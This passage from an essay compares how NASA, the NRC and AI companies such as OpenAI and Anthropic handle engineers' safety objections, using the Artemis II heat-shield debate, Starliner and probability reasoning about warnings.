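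STS-121 differs from Challenger mainly in how the objection was handled. Griffin, who made the decision, may have been wrong to overrule the objectors, but he heard from them directly, gave reasons that addressed their objection, and left their disagreement on the record.

### The heat shield on Artemis II

The Orion capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, with chunks missing from its heat shield. Engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the shield's material, Avcoat, and cracked it. The next capsule, which would carry four astronauts on Artemis II, already had a shield made to the same formula. NASA kept the shield but chose a steeper, shorter path through the atmosphere. It considered a redesign too slow and another re-entry test too expensive, according to Scientific American's *40 years after Challenger disaster, NASA faces safety fears on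 Artemis II* (2026).

Charlie Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield expert, argued that NASA should not launch because it did not understand the physics of the cracking and so couldn't know the worst case. Dan Rasky, a heat-shield engineer who had recently retired from NASA, called the decision "reckless". Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, also had doubts at first, but he came to support the flight after NASA recruited him to review its investigation.

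Olivas agreed with Camarda that nobody had a full physical model of how Avcoat cracks, but thought one was almost impossible to build. NASA had instead run simulations that made the pessimistic assumption that any block reaching a certain temperature inside would crack and lose a whole layer, exposing the rest to more heat. The capsule survived in repeated simulations, and a separate analysis found that the crew cabin would stay intact even if an entire block fell off.

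Chang's *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission* traces the dispute to how much certainty NASA needed when a perfect answer was impossible. Olivas said the engineers were grateful that he had "forced them to basically prove it", which suggests that the burden of proof was on those who wanted to fly. Camarda thought their proof fell short. Reasonable people can disagree about how much proof is enough even when nobody has shifted the burden onto those who object.

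The critics thought the Artemis II mission would probably succeed. Camarda guessed that the crew had a 95% chance of returning safely. Ed Pope, a materials expert, put the risk of heat-shield failure between 1 in 50 and 1 in 5, according to Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*. Their objections were consistent with these forecasts, because at a 5% risk, waiting makes sense if losing the crew would be more than twenty times as bad as a delay that removed the danger.

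Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and splashed down safely on 10 April. NASA (2026) reported soon afterwards that its heat shield had performed as expected and lost far less charred material than the one on Artemis I. By October, NASA had counted nine damaged spots on the main part of the shield, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026).

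### What a good outcome shows

The safe landing and the inspection of the shield are very different kinds of evidence. If someone initially thought a 5% risk, Camarda's figure, and a 0.1% risk were equally likely, one safe landing would lower the chance that Camarda was right only from 50% to 49%. It would take 59 safe landings in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

The inspection is much stronger evidence because engineers could use it to test NASA's explanation of the damage. If trapped gas had cracked the shield during a long re-entry, a shorter one should cause less damage. Suppose such a large improvement had an 80% chance of appearing if NASA's explanation was right and a 10% chance if it was wrong. Someone who initially thought the explanation was equally likely to be right or wrong should now be 89% confident in it. Camarda's claim that NASA did not understand the problem looks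 weaker than it did in March, although nine spots on one shield can't rule out a rare failure.

Neither result settles whether NASA had enough evidence before the launch, because a careless decision can still turn out well. Success may also make the next exception easier. An article in The Space Review compared NASA's choice with the normalisation of deviance and argued that an organisation that has accepted such a risk cannot know when the risk has become too great. NASA did change the material for Artemis III, rather than treat one good flight as a reason to keep the flawed design.

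Safety staff at AI companies can use the same distinction. Someone who warns that a model might help build a weapon will probably not see a disaster after the release, whether or not the warning was sound. A better forecast is about something the company can measure sooner, such as the share of harmful requests that get past a filter in the first month. If that share is far higher than the company expected, there is good evidence for the warning without anyone getting hurt.

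### When people heed a warning

A warning that people act on is harder to check, because they never see what would have happened otherwise. In 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the space station on a test flight planned for eight days. Its thrusters malfunctioned, and after months of tests NASA decided to bring the capsule home empty. It landed safely that September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

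With hindsight, the astronauts would probably have survived the trip in Starliner. That doesn't make the decision to bring it back empty wrong, just as insurance isn't a mistake if the house never burns down. The same is true when an AI company delays a model and then has no accident. But the delay may be hard to defend, because managers who want to go faster can point to its cost, while nobody can show whether it prevented an accident.

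Sometimes releasing a model later partly tests whether a warning was sound. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, partly because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading news in bulk. It released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This suggests that the fear was exaggerated, at least for that model. The false alarm delayed the full release by nine months, which did little harm because GPT-2 had little commercial value.

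Although Starliner landed safely, NASA classified the flight in February 2026 as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Jared Isaacman, by then NASA's administrator, said the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership", according to Scientific American. An independent investigation had criticised leaders at NASA's commercial crew programme and at Boeing. It called leadership "overly risk-tolerant" and found that trust between the two organisations had eroded, according to Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026).

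Isaacman also said that more than thirty launch attempts had produced "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". The Space Review reported that he told staff that support for the programme had gone beyond reasonable bounds and created a "culture of mistrust". Engineers who distrust their leaders have less reason to expect a fair hearing for their objections. NASA already had a formal route for such objections, but this did not prevent the mistrust.

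### How formal dissent procedures work

A formal dissent procedure lets a company test each objection instead of stopping for all of them, which causes needless delays, or ignoring them all, which allows preventable disasters. In the original example, suppose a review costs a twentieth as much as a delay, upholds 90% of sound objections and rejects 90% of mistaken ones. The company then stops about 24 releases instead of 114 and still prevents about 14 of the 16 disasters. The reviews and delays together cost about as much as 30 delays. Even if a disaster costs only as much as five delays, the company avoids losses equal to about 72 delays, so the procedure saves more than it costs, whereas stopping for every objection did not.

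The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has a procedure of this kind for its own staff. It calls a formal objection a differing professional opinion. The main steps are:

1. The employee first tries to settle the matter informally, then submits a written objection that explains what is wrong with the agency's position and what the consequences could be.
2. A senior manager appoints a panel of people who were not involved in the disputed decision. The objector can propose candidates for one of the seats.
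3. The panel talks to the objector, studies the evidence and sends its findings to the manager, who gives the objector a written decision with reasons.
4. An objector who still disagrees can appeal to a more senior official.

Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that earthquakes on nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant should shut down until its operator showed it could withstand them. The panel disagreed, and the NRC rejected his appeal in 2014, but he got an answer to his technical argument and the public could later read both sides. The plant has run safely since then, but this is weak evidence that he was wrong because no major earthquake has tested it.

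A case under the NRC's procedure usually takes months, and submitting an objection doesn't automatically stop the disputed action. That may be tolerable for a plant that operates for decades, but an AI developer could release two or three models before the panel reported.

NASA relies more on giving particular people the standing to object. After the Columbia accident, it strengthened what it calls technical authority, which gives engineering, safety and medical specialists a chain of command separate from that of the managers responsible for a programme's budget and schedule. If a specialist and a programme manager can't agree, they set out the facts and their positions and take the dispute to the next level, if necessary up to the administrator.

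According to O'Connor, a dissent at a launch readiness review normally led to another review at a higher level, where someone with more authority could accept the risk. On STS-121 NASA could skip that step because Griffin attended the first review. The Thiokol engineers had no comparable route, and their objection went no higher than their own managers.

### Whether people dare to use them

When few people use a procedure for raising dissent, it is hard to know why. NRC staff submit few differing professional opinions each year, which could mean that they settle most disputes informally or that they are afraid. At NASA, Olivas made himself available to anyone who felt too intimidated to raise concerns about the heat shield, and nobody came forward. He evidently took this as a good sign, because he contrasted it with the culture he had found after Columbia. But frightened engineers might also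 have been wary of him, since NASA had recruited him as a reviewer.

People who raise concerns inside their company can still face retaliation. AIWI cites research that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure needs the same care as the number of wrong objections, because it doesn't show whether internal reporting is riskier than external reporting. If 95% of all whistleblowers start by reporting internally, they would make up about 95% of retaliation cases even if both kinds of reporting were equally dangerous.

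AIWI also warns that employees usually cannot enforce a company's own policy in court. Their protection then depends on whether the company follows its policy and on the law, which covers only some safety warnings.

### What AI companies offer

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if no rule has been broken. Both employees and contractors can use the policy, and anyone can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI (2026) dates to April 2024.

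Under the policy, OpenAI handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, promises an update within thirty days. Investigators gather documents and interview the people involved. A safety concern goes to the Compliance team, which consults experts. The policy sets no deadline for this review, which is "not considered a formal investigation". Intentional violations of OpenAI's AI safety policies count as misconduct, so an employee who can show that managers knowingly broke a rule should get a firmer response than one who thinks the rule is inadequate.

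The safety review also has a narrower purpose than an NRC panel, which would examine whether the decision was technically sound. Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are and close the matter, or pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee.

This difference could have mattered to the two employees who warned executives about poorly monitored tests. The executives had the authority to decide and had read the warning. If the employees had then gone to Compliance, the policy would have allowed it either to find that the proper people had considered the issue or to send the warning to the board committee.

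OpenAI says safety concerns often require a lot of context and can involve good-faith disagreement, so it prefers to discuss them in the course of normal work. This is reasonable, because formally investigating every doubt would be slow and might discourage people from mentioning small ones. But the NRC also deals with good-faith disagreement, and its panels can examine a technical judgment without accusing anyone of misconduct.

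Other developers have published less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records that xAI and Anthropic said they had unpublished internal policies, while the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that Alibaba, in its code of ethics, tells employees to report violations to a compliance officer and promises no retaliation.

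Anthropic has published a reporting policy that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software, and research partners and evaluation organisations also appear to be covered. The narrow scope is a drawback for someone who thinks Anthropic followed the Responsible Scaling Policy but made a dangerous decision. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who knows the rules well but also helps make the decisions that a report might criticise.

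The table compares the two companies' channels with the older procedures.

| Procedure | Anonymity | Duty to answer | Independence | Power to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC differing professional opinion | Difficult, because the panel talks to the objector | Written decision with reasons, and an appeal | Panel members from outside the dispute | Not automatic |
| NASA technical authority | No, specialists object openly | A higher official decides | Separate chain of command | A dissent can send the decision to a higher level |
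| OpenAI safety concern | Yes | Notice when the review ends, with no deadline in the policy | Company staff, who may involve the board | None in the policy |
| Anthropic report of a policy breach | Yes | Monthly updates if California's law applies | An officer who shares release decisions | Depends on that officer and the chief executive |

California's law also requires OpenAI to give monthly updates on reports the law covers, but an update may not include a reasoned answer. Independent checks on these channels are rare too. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve developers they studied at 0% for involving internal auditors in their safety frameworks.

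Keeping an objector anonymous can make it harder to answer the objection properly. In a team of five, the technical details of a report may reveal who wrote it, and a panel that can't question the author may misunderstand the evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a representative could argue the objector's case. She proposed this for a hypothetical government project to build AGI, but a company could do the same. She also wanted the reporting channel to resolve disputes, not just receive reports.

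Giving every employee the power to stop a release would be unwise if false alarms are as common as in the original example. That power might also make false alarms more common, because anyone who disliked a launch for other reasons could use a safety objection to block it. A hold of two or three days, while experts from outside the project examine a written objection, would delay the release much less. For a company that releases a model every seven weeks, the hold would last about a twentieth of the time between releases.
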